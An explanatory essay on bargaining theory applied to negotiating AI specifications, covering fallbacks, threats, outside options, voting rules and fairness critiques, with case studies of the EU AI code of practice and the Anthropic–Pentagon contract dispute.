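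A status quo fallback is the most exposed to threats if it means whatever would really happen without an agreement. Suppose the existing grid controller is the fallback, at (70, 10), and the residents commit to a legal campaign that would take 6 points from each side if the talks fail. The fallback drops to (64, 4), and the Nash solution moves from (83.3, 50) to (81.3, 56). The residents gain, although both sides would lose the same number of points from the campaign, because on that part of the frontier each point the operator gives up gives the residents three. If the designer instead uses the situation on a particular date as the fallback, a campaign announced later has no effect on it. The date should fall before the parties learn about the negotiation, or they will act to change the fallback just before that date.

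Lawsuits and strikes don't change a random-dictator fallback, but a party can put a threat into the specification it submits. In the earlier example with three stakeholders, the hospitals' favourite policy is worth 10 to the factories and 30 to the households. If another policy is equally good for the hospitals and worth nothing to the others, the hospitals can submit it instead, which lowers the factories' fallback from 40 to 36.7 and the households' from 50 to 40. This is another form of the $1,000 threat, and the hospitals lose nothing by making it. The designer could prevent it by breaking ties in favour of the other stakeholders. Hospitals that would sacrifice a little of their own utility to hurt the others are harder to stop, especially if the lottery is only calculated and never run, because they will never have to live with the policy they submitted. Dalrymple's rule that no dictator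 may leave anyone worse off than they would be without superintelligence would limit the damage.

With a worst-case fallback, a party can lower another party's fallback without making a threat. It only has to acquire the means to do something terrible to that party. If the designer fixes the list of outcomes before the talks, the list must also exclude any outcome that a stakeholder creates later.

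Groups of stakeholders can also make threats together. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend the Nash solution to such cases by treating what a group could obtain as the minimum its members must receive together, instead of subtracting it from their payoffs as a fallback. Suppose three parties share 90 and have fallbacks of 0, and two of them could get 70 by acting together. The parties receive 35, 35 and 20 if the 70 is treated as a minimum, but 41.7, 41.7 and 6.7 if it is treated as a fallback of 35 for each of the two. If the two could get only 50 together, the minimum would not change the outcome, because an equal split already gives them 60.

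Fixing the fallback in advance removes the reward for later threats, but it gives the parties a reason to fight over the rule that fixes it. Lobbying for a favourable date or list of outcomes can benefit a party as much as a threat would have.

A fixed fallback doesn't prevent anyone from doing harm. If a supplier can still shut down a hospital's systems, the hospital may pay it off privately or accept a worse specification than the formula gives. The parties therefore need a way to enforce the rule, such as a contract that requires the supplier to keep the service running while they negotiate and to pay for the damage if it doesn't.

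## Outside options and the power to walk away

A hospital that dislikes its AI supplier's terms may be able to buy from someone else. Its outside option is what it would get by leaving the talks for good. Economists have often used outside options as the fallbacks in the Nash formula. But a party has no reason to take its outside option unless leaving is better than the deal on offer, so a mediocre alternative can be worth much less in a negotiation than the formula implies.

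### Taking turns to make offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining as a series of offers. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. Each delay makes an eventual agreement worth less to both parties.

Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and the total shrinks by 10% after each refusal. A party that refuses makes the next offer, but with 10% less to divide, so it will accept 90% of what a proposer can expect to keep. If the proposer keeps *x*, the other party gets 0.9*x*. The shares add up to 100, so *x* is 52.6. The first proposer offers 47.4, and the other party accepts at once. If the total shrinks by only 1% after each refusal, the shares are 50.25 and 49.75, and it hardly matters who goes first.

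*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the outcome of such offers approaches a Nash solution when the pressure to settle is very small, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from fear that the talks will break down.

Now suppose that the first party can leave after refusing an offer from the second and collect 30 elsewhere. The second party knows that the first won't turn down about 50 to collect 30, so the option doesn't change the offer. If the option is worth 60, the first party would leave rather than accept 50, so the second has to offer 60, which is just enough to make the first stay, and keeps 40.

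| Value of one party's alternative | Division if it is an outside option | Division if it is a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 30 | 50 and 50 | 65 and 35 |
| 60 | 60 and 40 | 80 and 20 |

The last column splits the gain over the fallback equally, as before, with the other party's fallback at 0. The middle column follows a result that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) use in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* when the time between offers is very short. If that time is longer and the party with the option of 60 makes the first offer, that party gets slightly more than 60.

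A fallback of 30 helps a party because the party receives it when talks stall or collapse, whether or not it wanted them to. Disagreement then hurts that party less, so it can hold out for more, whereas an outside option of 30 doesn't make waiting easier.

In the Nash formula, an outside option therefore belongs in a separate constraint. If *e<sub>i</sub>* is what party *i* could get by leaving, the formula becomes

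$$\max_{u \in S} \ (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)\cdots(u_n - d_n) \quad \text{subject to } u_i \ge d_i \text{ and } u_i \ge e_i$$

In the earlier example of the grid operator and the residents, a fallback of (0, 0) leads to an agreement at (80, 60). Suppose the operator could instead get 70 by taking its business to another town. It already gets 80, so the agreement stays the same. A designer who mistakenly entered the 70 as the operator's fallback would get (85, 45), and the residents would lose 15 points to a threat that the operator had no reason to carry out. If the other town were worth 90 to the operator, the agreement would have to give it 90, leaving the residents with 30.

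### What happens while the parties disagree

Negotiations can fail because a party leaves, an outside event ends the talks, or the parties go on disagreeing indefinitely. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein argue that the fallback should reflect the last two. During a strike, for example, it should be what the workers and the firm each receive while the strike lasts. Another job is an outside option, although economists commonly use it as the fallback in models of wage talks.

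If both delay and the risk of collapse put pressure on the parties, the right fallback is a mixture. Set the value of endless disagreement at 0, and let *b<sub>i</sub>* be what party *i* would get if an outside event ended the talks. If such events occur at a rate *λ* and party *i* discounts the future at a rate *ρ<sub>i</sub>*, its fallback is

$$d_i = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \rho_i}\, b_i$$

Suppose a regulator might end the grid talks at any time by imposing its own rules, which are worth 40 to the operator. If the chance that it does so is 10% a month and the operator also discounts the future by 10% a month, the operator's fallback is worth 20. If the operator is very patient, its fallback is worth close to 40.

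Patience also affects the bargaining weights, which in this model are proportional to 1/(*λ* + *ρ<sub>i</sub>*). If there is no risk of collapse, and one party discounts the future by 1% a month and the other by 3%, the more patient party gets 75 out of 100. A company with plenty of cash may therefore do better than a hospital that needs a working system soon, even if both have the same fallback and neither has an outside option.

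The distinction helps with the four meanings of "status quo" discussed earlier. Today's systems usually keep running while people negotiate, so they suit the fallback role. A rival system that a party would have to leave the talks to build is an outside option. In the earlier example, two countries could build a joint system or race. If the race would start only when one of them walked out, neither would walk out, so they get 60 each. If they are already racing during the talks, the race is the fallback and they get 45 and 75. So a pause in development during negotiations could change the agreement, even if nobody expects the pause to last.

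These results depend on when a party may leave. In the version above, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Avner Shaked studied a version in which a party can also leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as a trader might by hanging up the phone. That party can present its offer as final, and the model then has multiple equilibria, in only some of which the other side believes the ultimatum. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also find it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options with a somewhat different model.

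### Do people ignore weak options?

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested two predictions about outside options in the laboratory. The conventional one treats an option as a fallback, while the other is that an option makes no difference unless its owner would otherwise leave. The second prediction performed well in comparison with the first.

In Kahn and Murnighan's later experiment, people responded to bargaining power in the predicted direction, but less than predicted. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory implied, players with one seemed to expect this, and the bargainers often wasted some of the money. This gives a designer some reason to trust the theory about which side an outside option helps, but much less reason to trust it about the exact division.

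How a party acquired its outside option also seems to matter. Morita and Servátka (2014) studied a seller who can invest in an outside option before bargaining with a buyer. If both care only about money, the investment improves the seller's position. But they hypothesized that the buyer may see it as opportunistic and become less willing to treat the seller well, and their results broadly supported this. An AI company that develops a rival product during talks over a shared specification could provoke the same reaction.

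An outside option can hurt its owner even when everyone is selfish. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values a good. A buyer who values it little can show this by taking a long time to reply, since she loses less by waiting. If the seller can give up and sell on the open market, that buyer is less able to use delay this way. Buyers who value the good highly then can't always accept the seller's offer immediately, and the seller ends up worse off.

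### When a majority is enough

With three or more parties, the alternating-offers model predicts much less. Shaked showed that any division can be an equilibrium if three parties take turns proposing, all of them must agree, and a delay reduces the value of the total by no more than half. Theorists usually get a definite answer by assuming that the parties' behaviour doesn't depend on earlier offers and votes.

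Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, make this assumption to study how the voting rule affects the value of a good fallback. In their model, a randomly chosen member of a group proposes how to divide a total, and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, the talks may break down, in which case each member gets a fixed fallback. Otherwise the group draws a new proposer and tries again.

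Suppose three members are dividing 100, their fallbacks are 0, 0 and 50, and each failed vote carries a one-in-three risk of breakdown. If the vote must be unanimous, they get 16.7, 16.7 and 66.7 on average. Each gets its fallback plus a third of the remaining 50, whatever the risk of breakdown.

If two votes out of three are enough, a proposer needs only one other vote. Each member will support a proposal that offers it at least what it expects to get if the proposal fails, which is 25 for either of the first two members and 33 for the third. The first two therefore choose each other and leave the third out. The third gets something only when it is the proposer, in which case it gives 25 to another member and keeps 75. Its average is 25, while the others average 37.5. The third member's fallback, which was valuable under unanimity, now hurts it because a proposer would have to offer more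 for its vote.

Majority rule can also lead a member to vote for an agreement that is worse for her than breakdown. Suppose each of the three has a fallback of 40, so breakdown is worth more in total than any agreement. In the model, they still reach an agreement immediately, in which the proposer keeps 64.4, one other member accepts 35.6 and the third gets nothing. The member who accepts would prefer her fallback, but if she votes no, there is a two-thirds chance of another round, in which she might be the one left out.

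Miller and colleagues tested the theory with 240 students in Bilbao. Groups of three divided 100 tokens worth 30 euro cents each. Half the sessions used majority rule and half required unanimity. Each student played 30 games with changing partners, ten with each of three sets of fallbacks, and was paid for one game. A failed vote again carried a one-in-three risk of breakdown.

| Fallbacks | Predicted payoffs, majority | Predicted payoffs, unanimity | First proposals passed, majority | First proposals passed, unanimity |
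|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 77% | 46% |
| 0, 20, 40 | 43, 34, 24 | 13, 33, 53 | 78% | 30% |
| 0, 0, 60 | 38, 38, 25 | 13, 13, 73 | 79% | 38% |

Under unanimity, most first proposals failed, especially when the fallbacks were unequal, although in theory every first proposal should pass. Some students rejected offers even though they would have earned more by accepting. Proposers also shared more equally than the theory predicts with the people whose votes they wanted.

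The predictions about fallbacks were more accurate. Under unanimity, the player with the best fallback received the best offers and earned the most. Under majority rule, other players included that player in their coalitions significantly less often, but this reduced the player's average earnings by a statistically significant amount only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60. So the experiment gives good evidence that a high fallback raises a player's earnings under unanimity, and weaker evidence that it lowers them under majority rule.

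The voting rule can also influence whom a group sends to negotiate. Miller and colleagues describe a model by Bård Harstad in which districts elect representatives who bargain over a public project. A representative attached to the status quo gets a better deal if she is in the coalition, but she is less likely to be included. Voters therefore tend to choose such a representative when a project needs a large majority, and one more eager for the project when a small majority is enough. If a committee chose an AI specification by simple majority, stakeholders might send delegates who were easy to please.

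The Nash formula corresponds to a unanimity rule because it gives every party at least its fallback. A designer who computes a Nash solution and then lets a committee amend it by majority vote combines two rules that treat a strong fallback in opposite ways.

Several parties may also have the option of leaving together. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) models this option for distant agents who cooperate but can't communicate. Under the Nash solution, a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves. Whether any agreement is safe from this depends on what the remaining parties would do. If each party's actions contribute separately to everyone's utility, and a departing group expects the others to choose the efficient response that is worst for it, some stable agreement always exists. If the others would each pursue their own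 interests instead, there may be none. Two parties that cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody cooperated, so a formula that guarantees the third party what it would get without cooperation may give the other two less than they could get by leaving. In an AI negotiation, two large developers might similarly prefer their own specification to one negotiated with everybody.

### Who signed the EU's code of practice

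The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models gave companies a documented chance to walk away. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted it, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Each developer had to decide in the summer of 2025 whether to sign.

More than twenty companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the AI Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the code's copyright provisions.

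The direct consequences of refusing to sign were extra work and greater legal risk. As with the labelling code, a company that refused still had to show by other means that it complied with the law. The Commission said that such companies might have to explain how their own measures compared with the code, and could expect more requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to sign doesn't break the law, but if Meta did break it, the maximum fine would be roughly $5 billion, based on its 2024 revenue of about $165 billion.

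The outside-option model partly fits this case. A company had no reason to sign unless the code was at least as good for it as complying some other way, so that alternative limited how much the code could require. The model also explains why a company might stay despite complaining. Google's criticism didn't necessarily mean it would have been better off refusing.

In other respects the code was closer to majority rule, because it didn't need every company's signature. A company with a good alternative could refuse to sign, but it couldn't stop the others from going ahead. Meta's position still differed from an excluded member's in Miller and colleagues' model, because Meta kept its own way of complying, while the excluded member gets nothing.

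Letting companies sign individual chapters also made it harder to trade concessions between chapters. If companies must accept or refuse a whole code, its drafters can make up for an unwelcome copyright rule with a convenient safety rule. Once a company can sign one chapter and refuse another, each chapter has to be better for the company than its alternative to signing that chapter.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

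In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department. They later disagreed about the department's use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

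Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the main events from the later court opinion. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

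In a public statement that day, Amodei said the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to drop its limits. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

Both sides had alternatives to a deal. Anthropic had reported annualised revenue of $14 billion that month, so the whole contract was worth less than 2% of a year's revenue at that rate. The department had also signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department's classified networks within hours of the deadline. OpenAI said its agreement allowed all lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

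The supply chain label made this different from an ordinary case of two parties with outside options, because if Anthropic left, it stood to lose business with other customers as well as its own contract. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant risk, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also covered defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department.

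Suppose an agreement was worth 100, and Anthropic could get 60 by leaving. In the model of alternating offers, the agreement would have to give Anthropic 60. If the label reduced the value of leaving to 40, Anthropic could no longer credibly threaten to leave, and the two sides would get 50 each. Reducing it from 40 to 0 would change nothing. If the 40 were a fallback, by contrast, the department would gain half a point for every point it took away. A penalty for leaving therefore has a more limited effect in this model than in Nash's model of threats.

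Anthropic refused anyway, which is hard to explain with the model. The model assumes that both sides know what every outcome is worth to the other, and predicts an immediate agreement whenever one would benefit both. Perhaps no such agreement existed, because Anthropic valued the two limits more than anything the department could offer. Or Anthropic may have doubted that the department would carry out the penalties, or expected the courts to overturn them. The deadline also made the talks more like Shaked's version with final offers, where there can be an equilibrium in which the ultimatum is believed and another in which it is not.

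Both sides also had reasons to think beyond this contract. Hegseth's January directive applied to AI contracts in general, so an exception for Anthropic could have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. Anthropic's customers and employees might have cared whether it kept its limits. A two-party model leaves out both considerations unless the modeler adds them to the parties' utilities.

The courts have disagreed on a question close to whether the label was a threat, meaning an action chosen for its effect on the bargain. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security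 in the company's products. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a security risk covered by the law.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

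The decision will affect other suppliers' outside options too. If the ruling stands, an AI company that wants limits on military use will have to consider that it could lose more than the contract by refusing the department's terms. If the full court overturns the ruling, walking away will look safer, and the department may have to offer more to companies that are prepared to walk away.

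## Does bargaining turn existing power into AI rules?

A party with money, a dominant product or control of a government department usually has a better fallback or outside option, so it usually gets more from a bargain. Philosophers and economists raised this as an objection to bargaining theories of justice long before anyone proposed using them for AI. In the case of AI, the objection is that a bargaining formula would build today's inequalities of power into the rules and make the result look like something everyone had accepted.

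### The trumpeter and the pianist

In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide playing time between two neighbours who can hear each other, Matthew, who plays the trumpet, and Luke, who plays the piano. Matthew would rather they both played at once than have silence, while Luke would prefer silence. This gives Matthew the stronger threat, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

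John Rawls replied in 1958 with a variation in which Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke plays violin sonatas. By Braithwaite's reasoning, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked. Rawls thought this was clearly wrong, because being hard to disturb doesn't entitle anyone to more evenings. He objected to taking the parties' preferences and positions as given and calling the result fair, though he didn't object to game theory as mathematics or as an account of how selfish people behave. In his view, people should settle the principles before they know which case they will have to apply them to.

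Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls says that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, and mentions political power, wealth and natural talents. But Rawls was discussing principles for the "basic structure" of society, its main political and economic institutions, and he didn't require every contract to be free of such advantages. His argument therefore counts more against bargaining over an AI that would decide who gets credit or police protection across a country than against one hospital's negotiation with a supplier.

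The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about wages. Where jobs are scarce, workers may accept miserable pay because they could starve without it, and their agreement doesn't make the outcome desirable. Suppose an employer and a group of workers can produce 100 together, and their fallbacks are 40 and 0. The Nash solution gives them 70 and 30. Each side gains 30, but the workers end up with less than half as much as the employer because their fallback is 0. If the government introduced an unemployment benefit worth 20, the workers' fallback would rise to 20 and the split would be 60 and 40. A society can therefore make a bargain less harsh by improving the weaker side's fallback, without changing the formula.

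Sen (1987) also studied bargaining within families. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* considers how the outcome depends on people's perceptions of their interests and contributions, as well as on what they could get alone. These perceptions create a problem for a designer who asks stakeholders for their preferences. A woman who has learned to want whatever suits her husband will say she wants it, and the formula will count a result that suits only him as a success for both.

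### Fair gains from an unfair start

One could reply that the Nash solution divides the gains fairly, and that the starting point is a separate matter. The economist Ken Binmore rejected even the claim that the division is fair. He thought it was a misunderstanding of Nash to read his axioms as criteria for fair arbitration. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, agrees with Binmore about the axioms but defends the solution on other grounds.

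An outcome fails Mariotti's test of impartiality if another feasible outcome would be better for both parties once they swapped places. In his example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives two people gains of about 0.78 and 0.69, although they could have had 0.73 and 0.80. Swapping the second pair gives 0.80 and 0.73, which is more than the first pair gives each person. An arbitrator who doesn't care which person is which should therefore prefer the outcome with gains of 0.73 and 0.80.

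The test compares one person's gains with another's, which an arbitrator usually can't do because the scales used to measure them are arbitrary. Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only formula that is unaffected by the choice of scale and passes the test however the two scales compare. This supports the formula as a fair rule. But he applies the test to gains over the fallback, which he takes as given, so the deal between Sen's workers and their employer passes easily.

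### Parties with nothing to offer

The objection is more serious when one side has no power at all. David Hume imagined creatures who could reason but were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently but wouldn't owe them justice, which he based on people's need for each other's cooperation. The political philosopher Brian Barry called theories of this kind "justice as mutual advantage". He argued that they fail where we most need justice, since people usually appeal to justice to protect the weak from the strong. According to *Someone Else's Shoes*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, Barry thought Rawls himself had tried the argument from mutual advantage, attracted by the prospect of a definite answer.

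Severely disabled people are the usual test case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Disability and Justice* notes that disability poses a serious challenge to theories based on mutual advantage, reciprocity or hypothetical agreement. But the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf showed that self-interested people can sustain a practice of helping the vulnerable if they refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't help. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* accepts that this proves a mutual-advantage theory can protect the vulnerable, but concedes that the theory can't guarantee their protection. If everyone ignores the vulnerable and no one is punished for it, people may also have no selfish reason to change.

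Future people and animals can't take part even in this indirect way, because they can't refuse to cooperate with anyone. But the Nash formula doesn't require a party to be able to hurt or help the others. Once a designer lists a party and gives it a utility and a fallback, the product includes a factor for that party. Barry's objection therefore applies mainly to the decision about whom to list.

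Suppose farmers and a city are negotiating a specification for an AI that pumps groundwater, and people who will live there in 50 years also have an interest in it.

| | Farmers | City | Future residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Fast pumping | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Slow pumping | 45 | 45 | 80 |

If only the farmers and the city count, the Nash solution is fast pumping, since 30 × 30 is more than 25 × 25. If future residents also have a representative, the solution is slow pumping, with a product of 50,000 against 18,000 for fast pumping. Including the future residents changes the result even if they have no power.

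Their representative still has to get the fallback right. If the designer sets it at a catastrophic drought worth −500 to them, the solution returns to fast pumping, because either specification then counts as an enormous gain for them. For farmed hens, a status quo fallback would be life in today's cages, so a slightly larger cage would count as a benefit. Somebody also has to estimate the hens' utilities, and the hens can't object if the estimates are wrong.

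### Agreements that ignore power may not last

The economist James Buchanan gave a practical reason why any real agreement has to start from the actual distribution of power. He imagined people without laws who produce goods, steal from each other and defend what they have, so their strengths determine how much each ends up with. They can all gain by disarming and recognising each other's property, but a strong person will accept only an agreement that improves on what he could get by force. If an agreement gives someone much less than he could expect from new negotiations, he has a reason to break it. Buchanan didn't claim that the original distribution was just.

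Binmore also takes the present state of society as the starting point. He thinks a social contract has to be self-policing, because no outside authority can force a whole society to keep its promises. People can therefore use ideas of fairness to choose only among arrangements they have reason to keep.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this argument to AI. It argues that building an AI that impartially serves humanity's combined preferences is politically infeasible, because doing so would conflict with the incentives of every developer with a realistic chance of success. It proposes that stakeholders negotiate standards suited to the role of each kind of AI system, so that largely self-interested parties have reasons to keep to them.

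These arguments show that a designer has to take power into account, but not that power should set the fallback. The existing grid controller is worth 70 to the operator and 10 to the residents. If each side must get at least that much, the agreement can lie anywhere on the frontier from (70, 65) to (96.7, 10). The operator could therefore accept an agreement that gives the residents anywhere from 10 to 65 points. The designer can treat 70 as a minimum, like an outside option, and use a fairer fallback to choose within the range. If the fallback is a randomly chosen dictator, for example, the operator gets 75.

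Buchanan could answer that the operator will compare its 75 points with what it would win in new talks, which might be the 83.3 that the Nash solution gives when the existing system is the fallback. The agreement should survive if the operator would lose more than the 8.3-point difference by reopening it, for example because it would have to replace a certified controller or break a law. So the argument from stability is weaker when a powerful party would lose a lot by leaving, as it would where enforcement is good.

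### Cleaning up the starting point

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to base morality on bargaining among self-interested people, but he didn't think they should bargain from whatever they had seized. In his example, masters who spend a great deal on controlling their slaves offer to stop the coercion if the slaves will keep serving voluntarily. Both sides would be better off, but once the coercion stops, the former slaves have no reason to serve. Gauthier concluded that people will willingly keep an agreement only if its starting point is free of coercion. He thus used stability, which was Buchanan's own concern, to argue against starting from existing power.

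Gauthier's remedy, adapted from John Locke, was a rule that nobody may improve their own position by making someone else worse off, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The parties have to remove any gains that break this rule before bargaining starts.

In the grid example, suppose the operator gets 20 of its 70 points by pushing its power shortages onto the residents, who lose 30 points as a result. Removing both effects changes the fallback from (70, 10) to (50, 40).

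| Fallback | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | (83.3, 50) | (85.8, 42.6) |
| After removing the operator's gains from shifting shortages | (80, 60) | (74.1, 63.0) |

The change is larger in the last column, which is the relevant one for Gauthier because his bargaining rule coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when there are two parties. Even there, the operator gets more than its present 70, so it would have no reason to leave the negotiation.

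It is hard to decide what counts as making someone worse off. Gauthier compares a person's situation with what it would have been if the other party had been absent. Without the operator, the residents might have no electricity, in which case the operator has only helped them, however unreliable the supply. But if the town owns the power lines and could have hired another company, the shortages leave the residents worse off. To choose between these comparisons, we have to know what the residents were entitled to.

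AI companies raise the same problem. A writer who loses commissions to a language model would have been better off if its developer hadn't existed. But she would also have been better off without a talented rival, and Gauthier didn't regard ordinary market competition as wrongful. The cases differ if writers have a right to control the use of their work in training, which the parties dispute. Gauthier believed that his condition could generate rights, starting from each person's right to their own body and abilities. But a designer seems to need the disputed rights settled before the condition can produce a fallback.

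It also does nothing for parties who can't contribute. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

### Correcting the weights

A designer could keep the fallbacks unchanged and give the weaker party a larger bargaining weight. If two parties divide 100 and have fallbacks of 30 and 10, equal weights give them 60 and 40. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give them 50 each. If the stronger party's fallback is 60, no weights can produce an equal split, since the formula never gives a party less than its fallback.

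The designer could find the weights of 1/3 and 2/3 only after deciding that each party should get 50. Corrective weights therefore express a judgment about fairness, and whoever makes that judgment takes over some of the stronger party's power. If the designer always adjusts the weights to reach the same split, the parties at least have no reason to improve their fallbacks within the range where weights can still produce that split.

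Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest other ways to give some people more influence. To judge whether an AI's output is harmful, a designer might consult the people any harm would affect most, or even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The designer might also give copyright holders a veto over the copying of their work, even if most users would enjoy the copies. These rules give people more influence because they have a stake or a claim, regardless of what they could do to the others. But the designer still has to decide who is affected and which claims are valid.

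### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls's solution was to have people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their place in society and so can't exploit their advantages.

If we choose the grid specification behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which side we will be on, we don't need to consider what would happen if talks failed. Someone with an equal chance of being the operator or the residents, who cares only about the average payoff, picks (80, 60) because it has the largest total. Someone who wants to protect whichever side does worse picks (66.7, 66.7).

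Behind the veil of ignorance, we have to decide how to compare the two sides' utilities and who the chooser might turn out to be. If each of the residents' points counts for three of the operator's, the highest average is at the residents' favourite specification, (0, 100). If there are 1,000 residents and one company, and the chooser is equally likely to be any of them, the average again favours the residents almost completely. The veil removes the parties' power but gives a good deal of it to the person who sets the exchange rate between utilities and the list of who the chooser might be.

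Weidinger and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance on rules for AI in 2023, in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants chose whether an AI assistant helping a group whose members started from unequal positions should put the worst-off first or try to maximise the group's total. People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They also gave fairness as a reason more often, and were more likely to keep to their choice when learning their position gave them a selfish reason to change it. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained the difference.

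This is good evidence that hiding people's positions changes which rules they choose. But the researchers decided which principles people could choose from and who belonged to the group, and in a real negotiation the parties would fight over both. Companies and governments also know their own positions. They could adopt a rule that members of the public had chosen behind a veil, but a powerful stakeholder would first have to agree to that.

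### Letting an AI imagine the bargain

In "virtual bargaining", a person or an AI works out what the affected parties would agree to if they could negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning AI systems with such hypothetical agreements when real ones are missing or incomplete.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, develop this into a method. Because simulating a negotiation takes a lot of computation, an AI should follow simple rules in familiar cases and simulate the negotiation when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. They tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as deciding whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator who can't be reached. In half the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved, and in the other half it would bring a small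 benefit only to the rule-breaker.

When the researchers told models to simulate a bargain, the models gave nearly perfect answers in both easy and hard cases but produced the most text. When told to apply rules, they were quick and accurate in the easy cases but often wrong in the hard ones. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and effort. The researchers set the correct answers according to what would benefit everyone. So the experiment shows that models can find a mutually beneficial exception to a rule, but it doesn't test how they would divide benefits between parties of unequal power.

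A virtual bargain also needs a fallback. Levine and colleagues say that each person should end up better off than with their best outside option, provided nobody has used deception, manipulation or coercion. Their formula, the Nash product, measures gains from a "non-cooperative baseline", which can differ from the best outside option. The ban on coercion excludes some threats, but it wouldn't obviously help Sen's workers, who may be desperate without anyone having coerced them.

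Suppose an AI controls the heating in a block of flats and simulates a bargain between the landlord and the tenants. If it assumes that the tenants have nowhere else to go, it may conclude that they would accept cold rooms, but if it assumes that they could easily move, it will conclude that they would insist on warm ones. A simulation that uses the tenants' actual alternatives reproduces the landlord's power, while one that gives them better alternatives depends on the designer's view of what those should be.

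Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that mutual benefit may not be enough. They mention the view that an agreement is fair if everyone gains from a fair starting position, but lean towards requiring that the rules be justified to each stakeholder on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Tenants could reasonably reject cold rooms even if they would accept them to avoid homelessness. The stricter requirement addresses Rawls's objection, but it replaces a calculation with a judgment about what is reasonable. A tenant who disagrees with that judgment would also need a way to challenge it, since she never took part in the bargain that supposedly binds her.

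### Who writes the drafts

Existing power can also shape AI rules before anyone calculates a bargain, by influencing who takes part. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC writes the European standards for high-risk AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 of the committee's members in early 2025. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten represented civil society.

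These figures don't show who won particular arguments, and national standards bodies rather than individual experts cast the formal votes. Companies also have technical knowledge that the committee needs. But drafting takes a lot of unpaid time, and a large company can pay an employee to do it more easily than a small charity can. Equal bargaining weights wouldn't reduce this advantage, because it affects which specifications the parties consider.

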